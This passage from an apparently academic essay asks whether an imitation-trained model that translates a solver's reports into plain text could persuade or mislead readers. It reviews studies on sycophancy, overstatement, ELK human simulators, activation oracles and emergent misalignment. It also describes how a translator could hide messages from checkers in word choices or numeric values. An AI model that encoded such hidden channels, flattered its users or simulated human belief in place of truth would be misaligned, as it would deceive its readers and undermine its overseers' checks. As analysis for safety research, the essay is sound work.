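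The model that minimises the loss reproduces the average of its experts' probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that this average cannot do better than the best expert if every expert contributes equally to every kind of case. So pooling alone does not make a translator more persuasive than its most persuasive demonstrator. Lowering the temperature matters because it turns the average into something like a majority vote. Weak players make different blunders but often find the same good moves, so the vote removes many of the blunders.

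The same mechanism could strengthen persuasion. Suppose three writers each cover the same three kinds of report, and each knows the persuasive way to present two of them, so that two of the three writers use the persuasive version for every kind. A persuasive version persuades 70% of readers and a plain one 40%, so each writer persuades 60% on average. A model that imitates the writers also persuades 60% at temperature 1. Near temperature zero, it produces the persuasive version for all three kinds and persuades 70%, more than any of the writers.

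If only one writer in three knew the persuasive version of each report, the vote would remove it. Pooling favours what writers have in common, so its effect depends on their aims. People who independently try to sell compounds may share the techniques that work and fail in different ways. If they are trying to explain a result instead, they may share its main point but misunderstand it differently, so the copy could be clearer than any of its demonstrators and no more promotional.

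Pooling did not always help in the chess experiments. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and suggest that this left less for the vote to correct. They also found that low temperatures improved accuracy on reading-comprehension questions, but they did not test persuasion. They add that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

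Their limit on pooling also assumes that experts receive cases at random. If a manager gave each report to the writer who could sell it best, a model that copied the writers faithfully would learn each one's speciality, and at temperature 1 it could beat each of them across the full range of reports. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds skill selection and skill generalisation to error removal as ways a model can surpass its sources.

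### What the writer knew

Demonstrators may know things that the solver's report omits, such as who will read the write-up. Suppose they write promotional texts for investors, who commissioned 30% of the write-ups, and plain texts for chemists. If the translator sees only the report, it minimizes its loss by promoting 30% of the time, whoever is reading. The chemists' adoption rate then rises from 40% to 49%, although no demonstrator ever promoted anything to a chemist. The rate across all readers may be unchanged, because investors now receive fewer promotional texts. If the developers release the translator only to chemists, nothing offsets the increase.

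Because of the missing information, a copy of honest demonstrators can also mislead readers. Suppose the demonstrators wrote enthusiastically only when a follow-up test had confirmed the result, which happened in 30% of cases, and the solver's report never mentioned the test. Every claim of confirmation in the list is true. A perfect copy makes the claim equally often but has no information about which results were confirmed, so only 30% of its claims are true. Its total-variation distance is zero for every report, and readers adopt compounds at the same overall rate, but they adopt unconfirmed ones 49% of the time instead of 40%. The copy misleads readers even though the demonstrators didn't intend this and the training wasn't designed to produce it.

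*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses how this problem grows when a model uses its own output as evidence. In the paper's simplest example, an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. An imitator without that knowledge picks a box at random. Because the chosen box always contained the prize in the expert's records, the imitator treats its own guess as an informed choice and predicts with certainty that the prize is there.

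They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often. The demonstrator knew which one it was and chose it 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled mostly on a worse machine. When the imitator treated only the payouts as evidence, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

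A conversational translator could make the same mistake. If it guesses that a follow-up test confirmed the result and writes this in its answer, that sentence becomes part of its input. When a chemist then asks whether the compound is reliable, the translator may answer as a demonstrator who knew about a successful test would. The chemist could see this as a determined effort to persuade, although the translator is only continuing from its earlier guess.

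Causal confusion is a separate problem, in which an imitator relies on something that merely coincided with the demonstrators' reason for acting. If the confirmed compounds in the list mostly came from one laboratory, the translator might learn to write enthusiastically about anything from that laboratory. More varied pairs could break this association, but they would not supply the result of a test that no report mentions.

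Ortega and colleagues stress that neither more data nor a more capable model removes the error caused by missing information. The effect is small if the input reveals most of what the demonstrator knew. Developers could therefore have demonstrators write from the solver's report alone, for a single stated audience, which would also avoid giving the translator profiles of individual readers. Ortega and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to let the model act during training and have an expert who knows the missing fact show what they would have done at that point. A fixed set of pairs cannot provide this, because it records only how demonstrators continued their own texts. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning the correct behaviour from such records as an open problem.

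## Persuasive habits in the texts that people write

A model that imitates people well persuades readers about as much as those people did, at least on familiar kinds of report. How persuasive a translation model learns to be therefore depends on how people write when they put technical material into ordinary language. The closest studies cover related cases, such as press releases and chatbot summaries. None of them measured how readers were affected by texts from a model trained only on technical sources and human write-ups, and it is often unclear whether imitation alone could have produced their findings.

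### Translating for a purpose

Some translation scholars argue that every translation manipulates its source to some degree for a purpose. Theo Hermans made this case in *The Manipulation of Literature* (1985), a collection of essays that treats translations as part of the culture that receives them. André Lefevere, in *Translation, Rewriting, and the Manipulation of Literary Fame* (1992), grouped translators with critics, editors and anthologists, all of whom rewrite literature under the influence of patrons, ideology and prevailing taste. One of his cases is the German translation of Anne Frank's diary, which softened some of her hostile remarks about Germans. Mona Baker argued in *Translation and Conflict* (2006) that translators and interpreters help build the stories people tell about a conflict, for example when they choose between rival names for the same place.

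"Manipulation" in this literature means reshaping a text, which need not mislead anyone. The opposing ideal is fidelity. Codes of conduct for court interpreters, for example, commonly require them to convey a speaker's words without adding, omitting or altering anything.

The two views are easier to reconcile for a solver's report than for a diary. If the report gives an uncertainty of 20%, a faithful write-up includes that figure, and a program can check that it does. But the writer still has to decide whether to put the figure in the first sentence or the last, and the report doesn't determine which. If Hermans is right, any list of translation pairs serves some purpose, and developers can only influence which purposes it serves.

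### Press releases and the news

A university press release resembles the readable half of a translation pair, because it is a technical paper rewritten for people who will never read the original.

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the original paper and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in advising readers, claiming that one thing causes another, or applying animal results to people. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which "linked to" ranks below "might increase", which ranks below "increases".

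| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

A translator that copied these writers faithfully would overstate about a third of such causal claims, close to the 30% invented for the example of the new compound. Sumner and colleagues counted a claim as overstated only if it went further than the paper did. They did not judge whether the paper's own wording was justified, and they suspect that many papers already exaggerate.

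The strong link between releases and news does not prove that journalists copied the exaggeration, since journalists and release writers could both have drawn it from something in the paper. Journalists also added some exaggeration themselves. When the release had not overstated the causal claim, 18% of stories still did.

Exaggeration seems to have won the universities little extra coverage. Newspapers covered 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without it, a difference that chance could explain, and the results for the other two kinds of exaggeration were similar. Sumner and colleagues suggest that writers may exaggerate because they assume it attracts coverage.

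*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* extended the method to 534 press releases from eight scientific journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015. Writers' habits may also change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of releases with causal overstatements fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the publicity for the original study. The estimates are imprecise and the fall may have had other causes. Still, translation pairs collected from the same press offices a year apart could teach a translator different rates of exaggeration.

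### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Language models can overstate research as well. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They checked whether a summary generalised a finding about particular people to a whole category, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. One source reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as evidence that the drug is an effective and safe treatment for them.

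For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This is a ratio of odds rather than of frequencies. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would have. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

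We cannot attribute this result to imitation alone, because the models were finished assistants, which developers usually train on human ratings as well as on text. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may have preferred confident answers that apply widely. They also suggest that the models may have learned to overgeneralise from scientists, who often do so in their own papers. They tested neither explanation. The models overgeneralised more than the careful writers at *Journal Watch*, but nobody had trained them to copy those writers. A translator that learned only from such writers might not overgeneralise at all.

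Claude's summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the abstracts, while LLaMA 3.3 broadened up to 73% of conclusions. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by about three quarters, which fits the tendency of low temperatures to remove less common habits.

Overstatement can occur without a bad motive or a bad model. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied generics in *Generics in science communication*. These are statements about a whole category that omit words such as "some" or "most", as in "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate research conclusions in generic, past-tense and hedged forms. Laypeople judged the generic statements more widely applicable and more credible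 than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still.

A scientist can therefore mean a generic sentence narrowly and still leave a lay reader with a broader belief. A perfect copy of the sentence will have the same effect. The models' high ratings may help explain why their summaries use so many generics, although the published version of *Generics in science communication* adds that the ratings may sometimes be appropriate. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or an established consensus.

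Newer systems still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write reports on them. They extracted each report's main conclusions, searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them, and had a language model score how much each conclusion overstated the evidence. Depending on the set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated 25% to 27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93%. These systems are not pure imitators either, and the study has no human reports for comparison. Some of the overstatement may come from how the systems read. A smaller OpenAI model, for instance, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

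*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reported faithfulness scores of 89% for machine-written scientific summaries of cancer research and 62% for plain-language summaries by experts. But there were only ten machine summaries, and they were more technical and came from a different dataset, so the gap is weak evidence about which writer is better at the same task. The result is still a reason not to assume that human write-ups are a safe standard for a translator to copy.

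### Persuasion by example and by selection

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. One of the experiments compared learning from persuasive examples with selecting replies for their predicted effect. The no-incentive argument depends on this distinction.

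The researchers first trained two Llama 3.1 models, one small and one large, to converse, using 100,000 ordinary dialogues. They then fine-tuned copies on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Separately, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one.

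| Method | Change in persuasion (percentage points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Selection by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Selecting replies by predicted reaction increased persuasiveness far more than copying conversations that had worked, and it also made the models less accurate. This supports the argument's defender, who says the lack of a reader-based score matters in practice.

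All the models already had instructions to persuade, so the comparison measures what examples add to those instructions. It does not show that imitators are unpersuasive. Nobody tested whether a model with a neutral instruction becomes more persuasive when it is trained on more persuasive examples. The examples were also unusual, because AI models had written their side of the conversations and the researchers had selected the successful ones, so the fine-tuning was a form of filtered imitation. This selection may also explain the gain in accuracy, if many of the successful conversations came from larger models that made fewer mistakes.

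The small Llama model's result before any training for persuasion is more worrying for premise 4. At that stage, it had learned only to continue text and imitate ordinary dialogues, and neither step rewarded it for changing a reader's mind. When instructed to persuade, it still shifted opinions by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group, so it had learned how to persuade through imitation.

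A translator usually writes a single text rather than holding a conversation, which reduces its influence but does not remove it. For GPT-4o, conversations were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. GPT-4o had been trained on feedback, so this figure indicates how much a short text can persuade readers, not how much a pure imitator would.

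The most effective technique was to supply many checkable facts. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. A demonstrator who favours a compound could likewise fill a write-up with true supporting details, and every sentence would pass a fact-check. A translator trained to imitate that write-up would learn to persuade in a way that looks like thoroughness.

### Sycophancy before training on feedback

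Sycophancy, the flattery and agreement that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, is the reverse of persuasion, because the reader's opinion changes the text. But researchers have measured sycophancy at successive stages of training, and these measurements can test whether a model can acquire habits aimed at readers before any reader rates its output.

Earlier work connected sycophancy with preference training, in which a model learns to produce the replies that people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that some forms of sycophancy increased during this training, although another showed no clear trend. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also examined earlier stages, testing three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each main stage of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then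 teaches it to imitate example replies, by the same method that a translation model uses to learn from its pairs.

The table averages their results over the three models. The first test measures how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, the second how often it sided with a user's opinion, and the third how often its personal advice protected the user's self-image.

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
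|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

A score of 50% on the opinion test would be neutral. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the final level was already present after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also estimated how sycophantic the training texts themselves were. The fine-tuning and preference examples were about equally sycophantic on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

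Much of the fine-tuning text came from larger AI models that had received preference training, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that imitation is sufficient. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. The smaller models may have imitated a habit that human ratings had created in the larger ones. Reader feedback can therefore influence a translator through a machine demonstrator, even when nobody collects feedback on the translator itself. Developers who want to satisfy premise 3 need to know how their demonstrators learned to write.

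The base models provide a closer test of imitation alone. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of five model families multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how strongly each model favoured its own answer without the sentence (its lead) and how much the sentence reduced that lead (the push). A model changes its answer only when the push is at least as large as the lead, so the same push can change the answer of a model with a small lead but not that of a model with a larger one.

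Every base model gave some weight to such claims, and more to a professor's claim than to one from someone described as unreliable. When the user merely objected to an answer, base models largely kept it, while every later version gave way more often than its base, including versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Models can thus learn to defer to a stated claim from ordinary text, whereas backing down in conversation became more common after they were trained on example replies. A translator could defer to such a claim without ever talking to a reader. For example, if a solver's report arrived with a note saying that a distinguished chemist believed in the compound, the translator might write more confidently.

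Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 saved versions of 30 models and reached a partly different conclusion. They attributed an invented moral verdict to the assistant and then had the user disagree. In most of the models, yielding to the user appeared before post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and preference training. In OLMo 3, it rose sharply when developers introduced data containing instructions late in pretraining. Later training increased yielding in some models and reduced it in others. The difference between the two studies may come partly from the invented verdicts, since a model has less reason to keep an answer it would not have given.

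Huang and Cai also found that models with similar averages yield on different questions. For one version of Tülu 3, the checkpoint after preference training predicted where the final model would yield much better than a model trained differently from the same base, which was a poor predictor. A company that tested one translator could not assume that the results applied to another built on the same base model.

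Preference training can still make the problem worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the highly rated replies that the starting model already produces. On this account, the model learns the habit through imitation, and feedback strengthens it. This helps the defender of the argument, because a model trained without feedback avoids that strengthening. But it also refutes premise 4 as written, because the habit is already present when the feedback begins.

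### Changing the pairs

If the influence comes from the demonstrators, developers could change what the demonstrators write. They could generate the readable texts by rule, or have people write them in a controlled language, which permits only certain words and sentence patterns. A rule might require every text to give the estimate first, then its uncertainty, then the conditions under which the solver obtained it. It could also forbid generics and require the past tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee suggest developers have models use when reporting findings. The people who write the rule still decide what comes first, but they decide it once and in public, and the order cannot change with the sponsor of the compound.

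The drawback is that a rule good enough to write all the pairs could also write the final texts, which would make the translator unnecessary. The translator is useful mainly for reports that the rule cannot handle, and its behaviour on those reports is the hardest to predict from the pairs.

Developers could instead hire writers with no stake in what readers choose. Their pay would not depend on sales, coverage or readers' approval, and they would not work for anyone who owned a compound. The *Journal Watch* summaries suggest that expert writers can keep to a paper's scope. Sumner and colleagues, by contrast, attribute exaggeration in press releases mainly to competition and self-promotion among universities and to the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time.

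Independent writers are hard to find, because people who understand a chemical report well enough to explain it often work for organisations with an interest in chemistry. Independence also doesn't prevent honest misunderstandings. A disinterested scientist may write "the compound reduces inflammation" and mean "in the mice we tested". Developers would have to check the texts against the reports, perhaps with a scale like the one for causal claims in press releases. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours for each set of paper, release and news stories. Even at one hour per pair, checking 1,000 pairs would take one person about six months.

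The most ambitious remedy changes what a model learns from a text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI could learn persuasion and deception from human behaviour. Their proposed Predictor is meant to avoid this because its training data present most texts as claims that somebody made. They call this step contextualization. Each record would include the claim's source and date, and only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements would be recorded as facts.

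Suppose that half of all compounds work. Sales staff write a promotional text for 90% of compounds, whether or not they work. Scientists write one for 16% of the compounds that work and 4% of those that don't. A promotional text from sales staff then leaves the probability that the compound works at 50%, while one from a scientist raises it to 80%. An ordinary imitator learns to reproduce both texts, but a Predictor given the author of each text could learn that the one from sales staff is no evidence that the compound works.

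Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. Contextualization also depends on accurate records of who wrote what, and it yields probabilities where a chemist may need an explanation. If a model trained by imitation turns those probabilities into prose, the persuasive habits of the people it imitates can reappear in that prose.

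A simpler version would label each translation pair with its writer's role and then ask the translator for a scientist's text. In the earlier example, sales staff wrote a quarter of the texts and promoted 90% of the time, while scientists promoted 10% of the time. With correct labels, the translator's promotional share would fall from 30% to 10%, the scientists' own rate, and adoption would fall from 49% to 43%. If a tenth of the sales texts were mislabeled, the promotional share would be about 13%.

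All of these remedies tend to make texts plainer, which does not always help readers. Peters and Chin-Yee grant that broad statements can make science more accessible, and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. A chemist facing forty measurements needs someone to say which three matter. This kind of emphasis influences the reader, but a translator without it would leave the interpretation to people who came to it for help. The translator's emphasis should follow the solver's evidence and stay the same if a different company owned the compound.

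### A trial of inherited influence

Developers can estimate how much influence a translator has inherited by comparing its texts with a literal baseline. For each of a varied set of solver reports, they would produce one version with the translator and another with a fixed rule that states the same findings without added emphasis. They would then randomly assign each reader to a version and ask whether the reader would adopt the compound.

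In the running example, adoption is 49% with the translator's texts and 40% with plain ones. The number of readers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.49 × 0.51 + 0.40 × 0.60] / (0.49 − 0.40)² ≈ 475

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The calculation assumes that readers' decisions are independent. If many readers see the same few reports, the trial would need more people, and its result might apply only to those reports.

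A result of "no significant difference" would be only limited evidence that there is no effect. With 475 readers per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a real effect of 4 or 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The comparison could also miss effects on rare kinds of reader. If 2% of readers are especially susceptible, each group would contain only nine or ten of them.

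A third group, reading the demonstrators' own write-ups, would help locate the source of any influence. If their adoption rate matched the translator's, the influence probably came with the pairs. If the translator's rate were clearly higher, the developers would look for a cause in the training or the temperature setting. Detecting a small addition would take many readers, however. If the translator promotes 35% of the time and the demonstrators 30%, the study must distinguish adoption rates of 50.5% and 49%, which takes about 17,400 readers per group. All the groups should see the same description of who wrote their text, since readers may trust a neutral translation more than a salesman.

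The adoption rate alone cannot show whether the influence was harmful. Readers of the literal version might adopt 40% of compounds, whether or not the compounds work. A clearer text might lead them to adopt 60% of the ones that work and 20% of the ones that don't. If the trial contained equal numbers of each, overall adoption would still be 40%, even though readers had become better at telling them apart. A promotional text might raise adoption to 49% for both kinds. The developers should therefore use old reports whose outcomes are now known, and count good and bad decisions separately. They should also ask readers how uncertain the solver's finding was and compare the answers with the report.

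Such questions would also reveal problems with the baseline. Readers may reject a compound because they can't understand the literal text, which would make the translator look more persuasive than it is. Some may give up before answering. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assigning them to groups, and checked their results by assuming that those people had not changed their minds. A chemistry trial could make a similar check by assuming that no one who dropped out adopted the compound.

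The developers would do better to use the trial to find the persuasive habit, correct the training pairs that caused it, and test the retrained translator on new readers. They should not use the trial to choose among several translators, because even picking the one closest to the baseline would mean selecting a translator by how readers reacted.

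## What a fixed set of pairs leaves undetermined

A list of pairs can only partly secure premise 5, that the model treats its readers as it treated the pairs.

In the running example, none of the 1,000 reports mentions who will read the write-up. One translator might promote the compound 30% of the time regardless of what the report says. Another might promote it 90% of the time when the report mentions an investor and 30% of the time otherwise. Both have a loss of 0.61, and more pairs from the same source would not reveal a difference between them. If a tenth of the reports after release mention an investor, the second translator promotes the compound 36% of the time overall.

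The model that training produces depends on what the network learns most easily and on what it had learned before, and the translation pairs determine neither.

### The solver's meaning and the writers' beliefs

So far we have assumed, for simplicity, that the demonstrators understand the reports they write up. Nobody can read a solver's output directly, so in practice they would rely on whatever they could check and might be wrong about the rest.

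Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A "reporter" answers questions about what another AI, the "predictor", has worked out. A **direct translator** is a reporter that states what the predictor has worked out. A **human simulator** instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the available evidence, and states that.

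The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with a diamond monitored by a camera. A thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera to show it still in place. If the predictor has inferred the theft, a direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator reports that it is still there, because a person looking at the picture would think so.

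The same thing can happen with the compounds. Suppose each report contains laboratory measurements, which chemists can read, and the solver's analysis, which they cannot. In 980 of the 1,000 cases, both the measurements and the analysis indicate that the compound has the desired property. In the other 20, the analysis shows that the compound interfered with the test and actually does nothing, but the demonstrators miss this and write that it works.

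A direct translator would give those 20 recorded texts a low probability. At 1% each, its loss on each text would be 4.6, which adds about 0.09 to its average loss. A human simulator predicts the demonstrators' mistake and avoids this extra loss, so training favours it. If the developers find the 20 mistakes and delete those pairs, the two models fit the remaining 980 equally well. Correcting the 20 texts would be better, because a model of the original demonstrators would then fit them badly. But a model of what a better-informed checker would believe would still fit, and it would be wrong wherever that checker is wrong.

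A human simulator misleads readers without any incentive to do so. When it writes that a useless compound works, its loss does not depend on whether anyone believes the claim. It repeats the error its demonstrators would have made, and the chemist mistakes this for the solver's conclusion. The chemist is unlikely to notice, because the text agrees with what the measurements seem to show. The chemist becomes more confident even though the solver has contributed nothing.

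Whether training would produce a human simulator depends partly on whether simulating a person is easier to learn than translating directly. The Alignment Research Center is most worried about cases where simulation is simpler and faster. That seems plausible for a translator built from a general language model, which already predicts what people write but wasn't trained on the solver's concepts. Direct translation could be easier if the solver's findings are written in something close to ordinary scientific language.

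The contest drew 197 proposals, many of which tried to make training prefer the direct translator. The table lists four of the ideas and why each might fail.

| Proposal | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator can use that state like a die, to choose among the possibilities a person would consider |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to turn into models of human behaviour | Training can find a scrambled human simulator that is hard to reuse |
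| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | The predictor may store facts so that a tiny change, like inserting "not", reverses the meaning |
| Penalise reporters that depend on many parts of the predictor | It can take fewer parts to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true |

The contest's judges thought of these failures as possibilities, and nobody had observed them in trained models. The center gave 32 prizes to proposals that overcame every counterexample it had listed by then, and some of the remaining counterexamples depend on further pessimistic assumptions. For one method, the center expected a real system to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. Such a translator would be hard to audit, because its accuracy on checked reports would be weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

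Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer for their Predictor. Its data distinguish facts from claims that somebody made, so a user can ask whether a compound works rather than what a chemist would say. The Predictor must also give the reasons for its estimates as statements in ordinary language and assign them probabilities. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network could still encode beliefs it can't express in words. A translator trained on ordinary pairs lacks this protection because every target text is something a chemist wrote.

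### Models that put neural activations into words

Researchers already build translators for sources that nobody can read, such as a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA (2024) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds:

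- **Questions about hidden instructions.** The other model has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone or behaviour.
- **Yes-or-no questions about a text.** For example, the oracle has to say whether a film review is positive or a statement true.
- **Missing words.** The oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that came before or after the activations it receives.

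The answers came from the texts that the other model was processing, which people can check, and not from anyone reading activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on information that no text contained. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for looking inside a network. On a task about secret instructions in a coded form, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

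These results give premise 5 some support. The oracles had never seen activations from a model with a secret, yet they did better than methods that researchers had tuned for the task. More varied training data also helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of example. But an accuracy of 21% would be far too low for a translator whose readers cannot check its answers.

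*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with these oracles. The oracles state false details, they give answers too vague to be wrong, and they may succeed by "text inversion", which means using the activations to reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and then answering from that text alone. An oracle that does this can answer correctly even if it has learned nothing about the other model's reasoning. It resembles the human simulator, because both can fit their training examples by reporting what anyone could infer from the visible evidence.

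Bauer and colleagues also criticise the LatentQA examples because the activations often don't contain the answer to the question, so the examples may teach an oracle to guess. For their replacement examples, a language model split another model's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part. It then wrote a question about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from the activations. Replacing only these examples raised the oracle's score on a set of tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where guessing scores 0, and all their changes together raised it to 0.44. Translation developers could similarly look for pairs on which a direct translator and a human simulator would write different texts.

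The improved oracles still often make up details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the accuracy of the answers given from 47% to 94%, but left 81% of the questions unanswered. Repetition removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it would not help against a human simulator, which would make the same mistake every time.

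Fine-tuning can also leave gaps that don't show in an average score. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether activations contain a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. A translator with a blind spot for toxicity could describe everything else about a compound accurately and still omit what matters most to someone handling it.

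### Translating back

Developers can check a translation without understanding the source by translating it back. A second model tries to reconstruct the solver's report from the translator's text, and a program compares the result with the original. If the text says that the compound works when the solver found that the compound had interfered with the test, the second model cannot recover that finding, and the comparison reveals the omission. Every readable text leaves something out, so the developers would still have to decide which omissions matter.

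Many entrants in the ELK contest proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers help a second AI with some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's activations. Natural Language Autoencoders, a method from 2026, belong to the same family, since an autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input, in this case through a text. Bauer and colleagues expect this method to become a better way to prepare activation oracles.

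A text can carry information that its readers do not see. If a write-up has 20 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "shows" or "indicates", the choices can encode about a million different messages. A translator and a second model that learned together could use these choices to pass on the solver's finding while chemists read that the compound works. The Alignment Research Center considers such hidden channels essentially always available.

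Contestants suggested removing the channel by changing the wording, for example by having a separate program paraphrase the text before the second model reads it. Others suggested restricting answers to a few options or requiring answers to different questions to be consistent. These measures make hiding a message harder, but a model could still encode information in claims that people cannot check. For example, it could report a trace impurity as 0.37% or 0.38% depending on the message, and a paraphrase would keep the number. The center counted the possibility of such encoding as a further pessimistic assumption, because an efficient code of this kind may not exist.

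Checking a translator by back-translation is risky mostly when the result is used as a training score. Training only on pairs doesn't reward a translator for hiding a message, so back-translation is more trustworthy as a test once that training is finished. If developers reject every translator that fails and train again until one passes, they create some of the same pressure toward hidden messages.

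Passing a back-translation test, even honestly, is weak evidence about persuasion. A promotional write-up that mentions a doubt in its last sentence contains the same facts as a plain one, so the second model can reconstruct the report equally well from either. The test can catch a human simulator that leaves out a finding, but it would miss the persuasive habits that a translator copies from its demonstrators.

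### Starting from a general language model

Developers would probably fine-tune a general language model on the pairs instead of training a translator from scratch. Such a model will already have learned persuasive skills from advertisements, fundraising letters and arguments of every kind, and the pairs may not determine what happens to those skills.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers call the harmful version of this "emergent misalignment", after a 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues describe datasets of risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and bad medical advice. Models trained on these datasets sometimes answer unrelated questions by recommending self-harm or expressing a wish to take over the world.

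To create test cases for their oracles, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on each of these three datasets, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation to limit such side effects. Only one of the six resulting models, the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, showed emergent misalignment. The Gemma model trained on the same advice did not, so how the same examples changed answers to unrelated questions depended on the model.

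Six models are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a promotional chemical write-up is much milder than advice that could bankrupt someone. Still, a translator trained on promotional write-ups might learn to promote only compounds, or it might learn to promote whatever it writes about. Mixing ordinary text into the training data may prevent the broader habit, but the translator would then look normal in general tests while still promoting compounds.

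The update rule suggests that training on translations alone would not specifically target the base model's persuasive skills for removal. A parameter changes only if moving it slightly would change the loss on some pair. If certain parameters mattered only for fundraising letters, their gradient would be zero on every chemical report, and training on those reports would leave them unchanged.

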